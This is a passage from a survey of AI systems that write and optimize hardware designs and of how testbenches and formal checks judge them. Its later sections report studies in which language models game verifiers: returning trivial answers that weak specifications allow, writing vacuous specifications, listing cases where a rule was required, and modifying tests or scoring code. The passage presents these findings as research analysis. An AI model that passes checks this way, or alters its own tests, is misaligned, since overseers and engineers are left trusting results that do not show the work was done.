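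*Unlocking Hardware Verification with Oracle Guided Synthesis* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SMART, a tool that generates properties without a language model or an English specification. SMART simulates the design to collect reachable states and uses a model checker to find an unreachable one. A synthesis program then searches for a formula that is true of the reachable states and false of the unreachable one. The model checker tries to prove the formula for the whole design. If the proof fails, SMART adds the states in the counterexample to the reachable examples and continues the search.

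(The paper defines a valid property in words as one that is true in every reachable state. Its formal definition has the inclusion the wrong way round, requiring every state that satisfies the property to be reachable. Read literally, it would accept a property that is never true.)

On 38 benchmark circuits, SMART's properties detected an average of 52.23% of mutants, compared with 22.25% for HARM, an older tool that infers properties from simulation alone. Only 8.4% of HARM's properties were true of the designs, whereas SMART keeps only those it can prove. Most of the circuits were described as individual gates. On the four written in the style engineers normally use for RTL, the average was 25.17%. SMART's properties describe one moment at a time, so they cannot express a requirement such as "a grant follows within two cycles".

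When Ye and colleagues removed the counterexamples, the average score fell from 63.1% to 32.1%. On some circuits, including one arbiter, it dropped to zero because the remaining properties were vacuous. This shows that feedback from counterexamples matters, although the paper elsewhere reports 52.23% rather than 63.1% for the same tool and does not explain the difference.

A score is hard to interpret without a description of the mutants used, and the scores in these two studies are not comparable because their mutants differed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 20 mutants per round and left invalid ones out of the count. Ye and colleagues changed every operator, true-or-false variable and constant in the source file, one at a time, and did not remove equivalent mutants.

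A high score is also easier to get than it looks. One of Ye and colleagues' examples is a circuit that outputs the largest of three 8-bit numbers, a, b and c. It computes d, the larger of a and b, and then compares d with c. The paper's two sample properties require the result to be at least a and at least d. A circuit with the last comparison reversed would fail this check, but a circuit that always outputs 255, the largest 8-bit number, satisfies both properties.

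In both studies, the properties come partly from the design they are meant to check. SMART goes furthest. If the design violates a property that an engineer expects, the tool rejects the property as wrong and searches for one that the design satisfies. Applied to the original arbiter, it could produce "the second device never has the bus while the first is requesting it", which turns the endless wait into a requirement. Such properties are useful for detecting unintended changes to a design that people already trust, but for a new design they mostly record what it does. The language model in the other study also had an English specification, so it could in principle have written a property that the design violated. The mutation score does not measure whether it did, because the score counts only inserted faults.

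### Requirements that nobody has expressed

A specification can be complete only for the signals in its model. For the repaired multiplier at the end of the previous section, properties can determine both the value and the timing of the output, and a completeness checker would then find nothing missing. The multiplier would still leak information through its power consumption, and the checker would miss this because the model has no signal for power.

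An automatic tool can list the cases that a specification does not settle, but it cannot supply a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the design. That has to come from somebody with the authority to decide what the circuit should do, such as the system's architect. In some of Bormann's commercial projects, the engineers had little written information about a circuit apart from its name, but they could still work effectively if such a person could make binding statements about its behaviour. Otherwise, they could only check whether the behaviour was plausible, for example whether the circuit kept in step with the circuits around it.

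## AI systems that write chip designs and the checks on them

In December 2025, an AI agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word brief into the layout of a complete processor. Other AI systems rewrite existing RTL to make it smaller or faster, and some write the tests and properties that determine whether a design passes. Most of this work relies on simulation, using tests from a public benchmark, the original design or the same AI that wrote the RTL.

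### A processor from a short brief

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe the agent, which their company, Verkor, built on leading language models. Their brief specified a simple 32-bit RISC-V processor with the basic integer instructions and multiplication. The processor had to average no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the agent was to aim for a clock rate of 1.6 GHz and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a standard speed test. Verkor also gave the agent a reference model, Spike, which is a program that simulates the RISC-V instruction set.

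The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it in a separate session, and then wrote the RTL module by module with a testbench for each. Next it ran whole programs on the simulated design and on Spike and compared the results. In one run, the design's third register write went to x5, while Spike's went to x2. The agent found that the processor had executed the instruction after a jump, which it had already fetched but should have discarded. Once the results matched for all the test programs, the agent revised the RTL to raise the clock rate, which reached 1.48 GHz.

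The brief called for a "cycle-by-cycle" comparison with Spike, but Spike models what each instruction does, not how many cycles a particular processor takes to run it. The agent sensibly compared the sequence of register writes and memory accesses instead. This comparison checks what the instructions do, but not how fast the processor runs them or whether their timing might reveal secrets.

When the brief left out the limit on cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at branches and at passing results from one instruction to the next. Such a processor could still match Spike perfectly. The brief presumably still asked for the best CoreMark score, so the agent would have known that speed mattered, but it had no figure to check the design against. When the brief included the limit, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and made sure the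 design met the target. Krishna and colleagues conclude that a brief has to be "extremely deliberate, tight, and verifiable/measurable".

The slow processors are a milder case of the same problem as the arbiter that never grants anything. Strictly, they are not examples of hardware that passed formal verification but was wrong, because the paper describes no formal verification. The only test programs it names are CoreMark and MD5, a hash calculation. Its title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the brief did not mention interrupts or the privileged instructions that Linux normally relies on, and the paper does not report running Linux.

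A factory also could not make the chip from this layout, because the layout uses ASAP7, a realistic but fictional 7-nanometre manufacturing process created for teaching and research. The clock rate is a software estimate for that process.

### Larger designs and their tests

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, May 2026) presented four more designs from an updated agent that used newer models. The largest, VerTQ, took about 80 hours. It speeds up language models by compressing the data they store about earlier text.

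| Design | Compared with | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption circuit | A standard software library | Published test cases and about 100,000 random inputs |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | A model based on the NumPy library | 918,000 inputs, random and chosen |
| Network switch that adds up numbers in the packets it carries | Not stated | About 23,000 packets |
| VerTQ | Python versions of its modules and data from a small language model | Tests of each module, and one run of the whole system on a short text |

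The number of tests means little unless one knows how a fault in that type of circuit would affect the output. The AES circuit contains 160 copies of a 256-entry table, and each random input looks up one entry in each copy. A hundred thousand inputs therefore test each entry nearly 400 times on average, and AES scrambles its data so thoroughly that a wrong entry almost always changes the output. Random testing is therefore strong evidence that the tables are correct.

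Testing is much weaker evidence for the adder, where 918,000 inputs cover about one in 20 trillion of the 2^64 possible pairs. If the adder had a flaw as rare as the Pentium's, which affected one in nine billion random divisions, 918,000 random tests would have about one chance in 10,000 of finding it. The agent also chose special cases that often cause trouble in floating-point circuits, which improves the odds of catching familiar mistakes. A proof would have been a realistic option, as Intel's experience shows.

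VerTQ could not match its reference exactly, because the agent used less precise arithmetic in places to save hardware. The agent, which had also written the design and the tests, had to trace each discrepancy and decide whether it was a bug. Most came from reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and hardware use, but one came from a fault in a unit that computes exponentials, which the agent then redesigned.

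Krishna and colleagues add that the new version can develop its own specifications from a general concept, which would spare engineers much of the work of writing them. But if the agent misinterprets the concept, the same mistake may appear in the specification, the RTL and the tests, which would then be consistent with one another.

In its AES brief, for example, Verkor wrote that it needed only "CTR mode", in which the cipher encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the data. The agent tested the circuit against plain encryption of each block, which is the right comparison only if other hardware was supposed to handle the counter. Verkor probably meant this, but the test's 100,000 matching outputs cannot confirm it.

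Neither Verkor paper reports a formal proof or a manufactured chip. For most of the newer designs, the agent targeted field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic users can reconfigure after manufacture, so mistakes are much cheaper to repair than in a fixed chip. The test results in the second paper still come from simulation. Krishna and colleagues name human review as the main bottleneck.

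### Loops that reduce power, delay and area

Some AI systems start with a design that already works and search for a cheaper version. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alpha-RTL*, train a language model on one design at a time. The model proposes a rewrite, and software compiles it, simulates it against a testbench and estimates its area, delay and power. Successful rewrites become starting points for new ones, and training adjusts the model to produce more like them. The reward is

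0.1 × syntax score + 1 × simulation result + 10 × (reference cost / new cost),

where the cost is area × delay × power. The simulation result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a design that fails gets no credit for low cost. A rewrite that passes and costs the same as the reference scores 0.1 + 1 + 10 = 11.1. Halving the cost raises the score to 21.1.

Once a design passes the testbench, only a lower cost can raise its reward. A faulty design that passes and costs a tenth as much as the reference would score 101.1, far more than a correct design that costs half as much. The reward therefore favours correct designs only to the extent that the testbench rejects faulty ones.

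Zhou and colleagues tested the method on RTLLM v2.0, a public benchmark of small designs, each with an English description, a reference design and a testbench. On the 44 designs that all the compared systems completed, it cut the cost by an average of 65.1%, compared with 26.1% for the best earlier system. Some individual results are hard to believe. The cost of an 8-bit adder fell to 1.4% of the reference, although any correct adder needs some logic for every bit. Zhou and colleagues say that a quirk of the timing software distorts the measured cost of a few designs, which they don't name. This may explain the adder's result. The adder might also give wrong sums for inputs that the testbench leaves out. An equivalence check against the reference would show whether it does, and would be quick for such a small circuit.

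Zhou and colleagues also optimized part of the XuanTie C910, an open-source commercial processor, and reduced that part's area × delay by 59.4%. The model made up to 3,200 attempts, and each had to match the original circuit on about 1,050 test inputs. The circuit has 49 input bits, so there are about 560 trillion possible inputs, and the tests only sample its behaviour. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless say the tests make the saving "a functional-equivalence claim".

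The main change split one 24-way decision into six groups of four, a standard technique, and the change looks right on reading. But the published code reads signals inside smaller blocks by name instead of connecting wires to them. Simulators accept this, but support in synthesis programs varies, so the circuit that passed the tests may differ from the one whose area was measured. Comparing the netlist with the original RTL would show whether they differ.

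*PRISM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but scores designs by adding their percentage savings in area, power and delay. A language model rewrites the design using one of 15 strategies, and the system discards any rewrite whose outputs differ from the original's under the testbench. A second model predicts which of the remaining designs will do best on these measures, and only those go to a slow commercial synthesis program. In a 45-nanometre process, the average savings were about 24% in area, 25% in power and 21% in delay.

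PRISM's instructions to the model also define correctness by the testbench. One strategy is to use fewer bits for numbers inside a circuit "when provably safe under TB [testbench] behavior". If the tests for a 32-bit adder used only small numbers, the model could remove most of the adder without changing any test result. The rewritten adder would comply with the instruction but give wrong sums for larger numbers.

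The two largest area savings in PRISM's results were for a fixed-point adder, which shrank from 547 to 38 square micrometres, and a fixed-point subtractor, which shrank from 417 to 17. The subtractor was originally larger than the benchmark's ordinary 64-bit subtractor, but after optimization it was smaller than PRISM's optimized 8-bit adder. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (Li, Mandell and Pan, 2026) lists the testbenches for both designs as unreliable, although it covers a slightly later version of the benchmark. Savings this large need stronger evidence than a match under those testbenches, though none of this proves that the circuits are wrong.

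A careful simulation filter can work well on small designs. In *POET* (Ping, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the test inputs, and a simulator runs them through the original design to get the expected outputs. The search treats a rewrite as equivalent if and only if it passes these tests, but a faulty rewrite can also pass. Ping and colleagues therefore also checked the 40 final designs with a formal equivalence checker, and all of them passed. When a language model wrote the testbenches without this method, only 35 of the 40 final designs were correct.

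Equivalence checking still does not cover power consumption. POET favours low-power designs, which it achieves partly by stopping parts of a circuit from switching when their results are not needed. If a secret value determines when a part is needed, the drop in power could reveal that value to anyone measuring it, as with the multiplier that sat idle after multiplying by zero. This did not matter for the 40 benchmark designs, since none is a cryptographic circuit.

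### How many passing designs are wrong

Li and colleagues, citing *RealBench* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), state that 44.2% of AI-generated designs that passed every testbench in RTLLM failed formal verification. *RealBench* criticizes earlier benchmarks for weak verification and introduces a harder one based on real open-source designs, with testbenches that exercise every line of code and a formal checker. But its abstract does not contain the 44.2% figure, and Li and colleagues do not say which models wrote the designs, how many designs there were or what the formal check compared them with. How the figure was measured is therefore unconfirmed, so it is safer to treat it as a warning about testbenches than as a general failure rate.

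If the check compared each design with the benchmark's reference, as is common, some failures may not be faults. When an English description leaves a case open, a design can do everything the description requires and still fail the equivalence check because it handles that case differently from the reference. The percentage also covers only designs that had already passed, from models available by mid-2025.

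*GateTruth* (2026) tested the RTLLM v2.0 testbenches more directly, using the mutation method from the previous section. Across 46 designs, the testbenches detected 56.8% of all inserted faults. The median detection rate per design was higher, at 74.0%, which suggests that designs with more inserted faults tended to have weaker tests. Thirteen testbenches caught every fault, and six caught fewer than a quarter. Zhou and colleagues and Abdollahi and colleagues both relied on this benchmark to decide which rewrites were correct.

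Tests that catch 56.8% of faulty designs let the other 43.2% through, but the share of passing designs that are wrong also depends on how many designs were faulty to begin with. Suppose a model writes 100 designs and 40 are faulty. About 17 faulty designs pass along with the 60 correct ones, so 22% of the passing designs are wrong. If 80 of the 100 were faulty, about 35 would pass along with 20 correct ones, and the share would be 63%. A better model can therefore lower the share even if the tests stay the same. A search that rewards designs for using fewer hardware resources may raise it again, because it can favour faulty designs that happen to use few.

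Real projects can have even weaker tests. *NotSoTiny* (2025) is a benchmark built from designs submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a programme that puts many people's small circuits on one shared chip. The projects' own testbenches passed 95 to 97% of the valid AI-written Verilog. They contained a median of one assertion per project and exercised a median of about 67% of the design. Zheng and colleagues recommend judging AI-written testbenches by whether they reject faulty designs, as well as by whether they compile and run.

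Tests can also be wrong. Li and colleagues examined 236 problems in three benchmarks and found 26 with defects that affect the verdict. In nine, the testbench itself was faulty. In eight, the description left something open but the testbench accepted only one reading. In the other nine, the testbench contradicted the description, so a design could pass only by departing from the description.

Li and colleagues ran MAGE, which normally uses feedback from the benchmark's own testbench to revise a design until it passes, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. With the testbench hidden, it passed 202 of the 210 sound problems and one of the nine contradictory ones. With the testbench available, it passed all 210 sound problems and eight of the nine contradictory ones. The feedback corrected real mistakes, but it also led MAGE away from the written requirements where the test disagreed with them.

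### Properties from the requirements and properties from the RTL

An AI system can derive formal properties from a description of the intended behavior or from the RTL. Suppose a counter should run from 0 to 999 and then restart, but a bug in the RTL makes it restart after 998. A model that reads the requirement will write "the counter restarts after 999", and the checker will return a counterexample. A model that reads only the RTL will probably write "the counter restarts after 998", and the checker will prove it.

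As with SMART in the previous section, properties derived from the RTL can only confirm what the current version does. Many systems give the model both the description and the RTL, which helps it use the right signal names. But the model may then interpret an ambiguous requirement to match what the RTL already does. Mutation-guided refinement makes such properties stricter but does not show whether they describe the right behaviour.

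SpecLoop, the system that writes English specifications for existing RTL, tests each specification by rebuilding the circuit from it. Chang and colleagues at National Taiwan University and the chip company MediaTek hide the checker's output from the model session that rebuilds the RTL, because the output could reveal details of the original that the specification omitted. Only the session that writes the specification receives counterexamples. Giving it counterexamples worked better overall than telling it only that the check had failed.

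If the rebuilt circuit still doesn't match, the model is instructed to choose among three explanations: the specification is inaccurate, it is ambiguous, or it was misread in the session that rebuilt the circuit. A fault in the original RTL is not among the choices, which suits a tool for documenting existing designs.

*FormalRTL* (2026) uses an existing software model of what the circuit should compute as its specification. The system generates RTL, compares it with the model using a formal equivalence checker, and uses any counterexamples to correct it. The resulting circuits are typically larger and slower than those engineers optimized by hand. The method also needs a trusted software model, which many new designs do not have.

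Li and colleagues' system translates an English description into a formal contract and then derives the circuit in small steps. At each step, a language model makes a design decision, and a proof tool accepts it only if the result still satisfies the contract. Because the contract is written before any RTL, it cannot inherit mistakes from the RTL, but it can still misstate the description. The system therefore checks that the contract is consistent and that it constrains every output and register. A language model also compares an English translation of the contract with the original description, and engineers can review the contract themselves.

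Li and colleagues' worked example shows how easily a contract can omit a requirement. The circuit starts with two numbers in two registers and has to find their greatest common divisor. The contract requires that the greatest common divisor of the two registers never change, so a circuit that never changes either register satisfies it without ever finding the answer. A check for unconstrained outputs would not catch this, because the contract constrains both registers. Li and colleagues left out the requirement to make progress to keep the example short, and the language model adds it later, during the derivation.

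### How often AI-written properties are wrong

Few error rates have been published, and they go out of date quickly. *FIXME* (2025) tested models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3 generation. On its formal verification tasks, which seem to consist mainly of writing assertions, an average of only 7.72% of the models' answers were functionally correct. The models were much better at producing valid syntax than correct content. They are now several generations old, so the figure is mostly of historical interest.

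The results from Li and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often current models write mistaken contracts. With Gemini 4 Argon and no access to the testbenches, their system passed 201 of the 210 sound problems. Two of the failures came from a type of circuit that the system cannot build. Every circuit it produces has a proof that it satisfies its contract, so a mistaken contract is the most likely reason for a finished circuit to fail. The testbenches therefore exposed at most seven mistaken contracts, or about 3%. The true rate could be higher, because weak testbenches would have missed some mistakes. The problems are also small and well known, and models may have seen many of them in training.

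A single percentage also combines properties that wrongly reject a good design with properties that are too weak. Somebody will investigate a wrong rejection, but a weak property may go unnoticed.

Stricter acceptance rules make it harder for an AI system to succeed. The repair system in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* accepts a design only if induction proves every assertion and the situations the assertions describe can actually arise. It had up to ten attempts per run to repair each of six faulty designs. It repaired one, an arithmetic unit, in all five runs and consistently failed on the others. Some of the rejected repairs may have been correct, since induction can fail to prove a true property. But the rule excludes vacuous passes and proofs that stop after a few cycles.

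No such rule helps if somebody changes the specification to match a faulty test. Li and colleagues did this deliberately for the nine contradictory problems. Their system passed none of them when working from the original descriptions. After they amended each description to match the benchmark's testbench and reference design, the system passed six. Each of the six circuits had a valid proof that it met its contract but departed from the original requirements.

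## What happens when an optimizer is rewarded for passing a formal check

Suppose a search program generates arbiters at random, discards any that violate P1 (the two grants are never both true) or P2 (if any device requests the bus, some device gets it), and keeps the one with the fewest gates. The original arbiter needs two gates. The search will find one that needs none, with one grant always true and the other always false. Both proofs succeed, but one of the devices can never use the bus. P1 and P2 together detected all four mutants in the earlier table, yet they allow this circuit. The program contains no description of what an arbiter is for, and nobody asked it to look for a weakness.

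### Gaming, mistakes and tampering

Specification gaming occurs when an optimizer uses a gap in the specification to score well without doing the intended task. An optimizer is any process that generates candidates and favours those with high scores, such as a search program, a training run or an AI agent that revises a design until it passes a checker. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) similarly defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the developers or users did not intend. Many researchers call this reward hacking, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses that term only for exploits of a reward or measurement mechanism and treats specification gaming as the broader phenomenon.

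Neither part of the test depends on what the optimizer intended. In November 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, took the same view of cheating in AI evaluations. In its view, using a loophole invalidates a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was doing anything wrong.

An ordinary mistake can produce the same circuit as gaming. An engineer might fix the first grant at "true" and the second at "false" while testing a bus, then forget to change them back. That mistake would occur whatever the checker measured, but the search program would not have selected its circuit if the specification had also included P3, which allows a grant only to a device that requested one. One way to tell the two causes apart is therefore to add the missing property, run the process again and see whether the fault goes away.

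*CktFormalizer* (2026), in which a language model describes circuits in the proof language Lean, lists 31 designs that Lean accepted but that failed in simulation. One, a register that should have had an asynchronous reset, gave the wrong output in 44 of 436 samples. At least one other failure came from inconsistent signal names in the benchmark. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the need to pass Lean's checks led the model to produce these faults, so they are best counted as mistakes.

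Tampering changes the check instead of the design, for example by deleting a property or overwriting the script that reports the result. NIST quotes the evaluation group METR, which saw models "modifying the tests or scoring code" to raise their scores. A gamed design meets the original specification and has a valid proof, whereas a design that passes after tampering may not meet that specification.

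The boundary between tampering and gaming is less clear when an agent writes its own assumptions. The cruder arbiter, which grants every request, passes P1 if one assumes that the devices never make requests at the same time. Adding that assumption is tampering if someone else had already set the assumptions, but gaming if the agent's job included writing them. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write program specifications, avoids this ambiguity by giving no reward to any candidate that adds an assumption or alters the program.

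### Why selection is enough

The arbiter search started from a specification with a large gap, but a small gap can also be enough if the search is long. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of the designs an AI system generates are right and pass a formal check, 0.1% are wrong but pass because of a gap in the specification, and the rest fail. An engineer who picks a passing design at random then has about a 2% chance (1 in 51) of getting a wrong one.

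Now suppose the engineer collects 100 passing designs and takes the cheapest, and that wrong designs are always cheaper than right ones. The choice is wrong whenever the 100 include at least one wrong design. The probability of that is

1 − (5/5.1)^100 ≈ 0.86.

The generator and the checker are the same as before. The increase from 2% to 86% comes entirely from choosing the cheapest.

At these rates, it takes about 2,000 attempts to produce 100 passing designs, fewer than the 3,200 that Alpha-RTL's model made on one circuit. A longer search can cancel the benefit of a tighter specification. If only 0.01% of designs are wrong but pass, the risk falls to 18%, but choosing from 1,000 passing designs instead of 100 raises it back to 86%.

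The calculation assumes that the designs are independent, which is unlikely for designs from a single language model. Similarity between designs can lower or raise the risk. If the 100 designs are ten groups of ten near-copies, the search has only ten independent chances to hit the gap, and the risk falls to 18%. But many search programs build new designs from their best ones. Once a wrong design ranks best, the designs built from it inherit its faults, and the share of wrong designs among those that pass can rise far above 2%.

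The assumption about cost matters at least as much. The table shows how the risk changes if only some wrong designs are cheaper than every right one and the others are never the cheapest. The last row assumes that cost is unrelated to correctness.

| Wrong designs cheaper than every right one | Chance that the cheapest of 100 is wrong |
|---|---|
| All | 86% |
| Half | 63% |
| One in ten | 18% |
| Cost unrelated to correctness | 2% |

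Which row is realistic depends on the gap in the specification. A circuit that leaves out a function usually needs less hardware, so a missing property tends to let through wrong designs that are smaller than the correct one. For example, the arbiter that grants every request needs neither of the original's two gates. A random mistake can just as easily add hardware, as in the mutant "g1 = r1 or r2", which needs an extra gate.

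Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested in software how much it matters whether a checker errs by being too lenient or too strict. They trained a small language model to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which allow or block an action according to ten facts about it. These facts have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which facts determined each decision and give every explanation a true score. One deliberately flawed checker tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize explanations that also cited irrelevant facts.

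After 150 training steps against the checker that rewarded padding, the model scored 0.940 on that checker, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One typical explanation cited eight facts when three had decided the matter. The harm recurred in all ten repeat runs, though its size varied and it was statistically clear in only seven. Training against the exact checker raised the true score to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Another flawed checker could not distinguish certain related facts from each other, but it rarely scored a worse explanation above a better one, and training against it still raised the true score to between 0.80 and 0.85.

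### Thompson's evolved circuit

Early examples of gaming came from systems far too simple to have intentions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program that was supposed to steer a boat through a video-game race but went in circles collecting bonuses. Such programs found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it.

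An even older, famous hardware example comes from Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex. His 1996 paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a circuit designed by artificial evolution to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a 10-by-10 block of cells on an FPGA. The program loaded each candidate into the physical chip, measured how well its output separated the tones, and bred the next generation from the best candidates. Thompson gave the circuit no clock and did not require it to behave digitally.

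After several thousand generations, the program produced a working circuit. According to the chip's digital description, some of the circuit's cells could not affect the output, yet it performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well in a different part of the same chip. The circuit relied on physical effects that the digital model leaves out.

It is debatable whether this was gaming. Thompson had deliberately lifted the usual digital rules, and the circuit did its task on the chip where it evolved. It failed only to meet the ordinary expectation that a design will also work elsewhere. The experiment also had no formal checker. When a checker judges a design only on its digital model, the design gains nothing from physics outside that model. The equivalent danger for modern searches is in their cost estimates, which are also models and can be wrong in ways that favour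 particular designs.

### Training on a verifier's verdict

The clearest published case of a model gaming a formal verifier comes from software. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write programs in Dafny, a language in which a specification accompanies the code and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. The model wrote eight programs for each problem. The training software scored them and adjusted the model to produce more programs like the highest-scoring ones. A program earned the full score if it verified and a partial score if it only compiled.

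The average score on problems held out from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1% over 430 steps. Scores include partial credit, so 58.1% is not the share of programs that verified. By step 500, the score on the training problems had reached 75.2%, but the held-out score had fallen to 53.9%. The whole run used about 200,000 calls to the verifier.

Tan then read some of the programs. One problem was a puzzle about packing cowbells, but its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program returned 0 for every input, and the verifier accepted it. Another problem asked for the area of a farm left after certain deductions. Its specification defined the correct answer with a function that computed a × b − a − b + 1, and the model's program called that function. Tan calls this behaviour specification hacking and notes that the verifier worked correctly in both cases. Tan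 also saw a weaker pattern, in which the model settled on templates that failed verification but earned partial credit because they compiled.

Only the cowbell program is verified but wrong in the sense used here. The farm program returns the right area by calling an existing function, which a sensible programmer might also have done. Calling it defeats the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to work out algorithms, but the program would still satisfy someone who only wanted the area.

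Tan inspected only the five problems for which the training software had saved the model's output at every checkpoint. The programs for these problems became short and changed little from one checkpoint to the next. The examples prove that gaming happened, but five problems cannot show how much of the 58.1% came from it.

To remove the weak specifications, Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate each problem on its difficulty, how faithfully its specification matched the task, and how much of the solution the specification revealed. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny problems in a larger collection. Of the 677 from the source used in the first run, it kept only 196. This suggests that poor specifications were common, although the filter also removed problems for being too easy.

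When Tan repeated the training on the filtered set, the held-back score rose from 0.3% to 24.7% and then fell to 9.7% by the end. The lower scores would make sense if gaming had inflated the first result, but the new problems were also harder and came from more sources, and the model had to write its answers in a different format. The filter's effect on gaming therefore cannot be separated from the effects of these other changes.

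A third run used a model with 30 billion parameters, which could make up to four attempts at each problem and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. In this run, Tan also deducted points from any program that changed its specification or bypassed the verifier. The share of held-back problems the model solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's abstract instead gives an improvement "from 9.7% to 31.1%", which appears to compare the smaller model's final score on one attempt with the larger model's result on four.

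### When the model writes the specification

Tan's model received specifications that were already weak. In *Re:Form* (2025), which also used Dafny, the model wrote the specifications itself, for existing code. The initial reward depended on whether the verifier could prove that the code met the specification. The model learned to write specifications so weak that they passed trivially, and the researchers had to add a reward for specifications logically at least as strong as a reference specification.

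This case is relevant to chip design because some AI systems write both the RTL and the properties used to check it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues list vacuous passes among the main risks of AI-written assertions. A reward based only on successful proofs would favour assertions that pass vacuously, since they are the easiest to prove.

Comparing assertions with a reference leaves much less room for this. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate English requirements into SystemVerilog assertions. A formal tool compared each assertion with a reference over a limited number of cycles. Equivalent assertions were given full weight in training, those weaker than the reference 0.6, and those stronger 0.4. The partial weights kept more examples in the training data, but Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker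 and stronger assertions can still violate the intended specification.

The finished model outperformed its 14-billion-parameter teacher model when both were scored with JasperGold, a separate commercial checker. Training had therefore taught it more than how to satisfy the tool used in training. This is only indirect evidence about gaming, because the average score could improve even if some assertions exploit the partial credit.

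### Passing without learning the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) compares what happens with and without a gap in the verifier. Each task describes several trains and their cars, labels some of the trains "eastbound", and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has only a blue car and goes west, a suitable answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". An answer that merely states "train 0 is eastbound" also gives the right labels, so a verifier that checks only the labels will accept it.

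Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming all the trains and cars and checking each answer again. The rule about red cars still works because the colours have not changed, but the statement about train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

Sixteen models or model settings were each given 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano, a small model, took 368 shortcuts, almost three-quarters of the total. GPT-5 took only four, although in one of them it disguised its list of cars as a general rule. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when it had more computing time to reason, rising from none at the low setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Most shortcuts occurred on the harder tasks, where finding the real rule is difficult but listing the trains is still easy.

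Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the training favours answers that pass. No model without this training took a shortcut. This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The classification of the GPT models is presumed, because OpenAI has not published how it trained them, and two of the three Olmo models known to have had this training also took no shortcuts.

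Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model in the same way, except that one was rewarded by the verifier that checked only the labels and the other by the verifier that renamed the objects. For about 250 steps, the first copy did equally well on both checks. Its score on the weaker check then kept rising while its score on the stricter one levelled off, and after 500 steps the two scores were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The second copy's scores on the two checks stayed almost equal throughout. Since only the verifier differed, the flaw in the weaker one probably caused the first copy's scores to diverge, though each copy was trained only once.

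Listing the cases would not work against a proof that covers every input, because there are too many to list. Formal verification of hardware therefore blocks this shortcut, unless the specification names only a few cases. It does not block the cowbell program's method of giving a useless answer that the specification allowed for every input.

### Reasoning training and the rate of gaming

Tan and Helff and colleagues studied models that had trained against a flawed check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked whether models also game specifications in new situations after training. They built eight settings, only three of which involve coding or work at a command line. In one, the model must summarize several articles, but one file is empty, and the grading script checks only that every summary exists and has the right format. Inventing a summary for the empty file counts as gaming. In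 two others, the model must write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which requires a wrong answer.

To measure the effect of training, the study compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further reinforcement learning intended to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and roughly quadrupled in the coding ones, rising by 301%. Much of the training had used coding and mathematics problems with automatic checks, and revising RTL against a checker resembles that training.

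Some of the increase reflects ability, because the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on the complicated tasks to have a chance to game them. In the pair with the smallest increase, the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models, and the second had another kind of training besides reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the companies' training data, so they could not tell whether the models were repeating exploits that training had rewarded or had acquired a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits.

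More time to reason also increased gaming, but only slightly and not in every setting. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit lowered the rate for nearly all of them but did not eliminate it. Someone has to know about the exploit in advance to write such an instruction.

The models in this suite date mostly from 2025. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that the newer Gemini 4 Argon tried in rare cases to game its grading during training, though it did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models game more often. One 2026 study of coding agents found that they generally do, except for GPT models, while another, *SpecBench*, found less gaming among more capable models. A model can game a check without intending to, but recent models often describe what they are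 doing. Rogero quotes a finding from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

### Whether it has happened to a formal checker for hardware

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system gaming a formal checker on a hardware design. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because few published systems reward RTL for passing a formal check, and a pass rate alone cannot reveal gaming, which raises it just as correct designs do.

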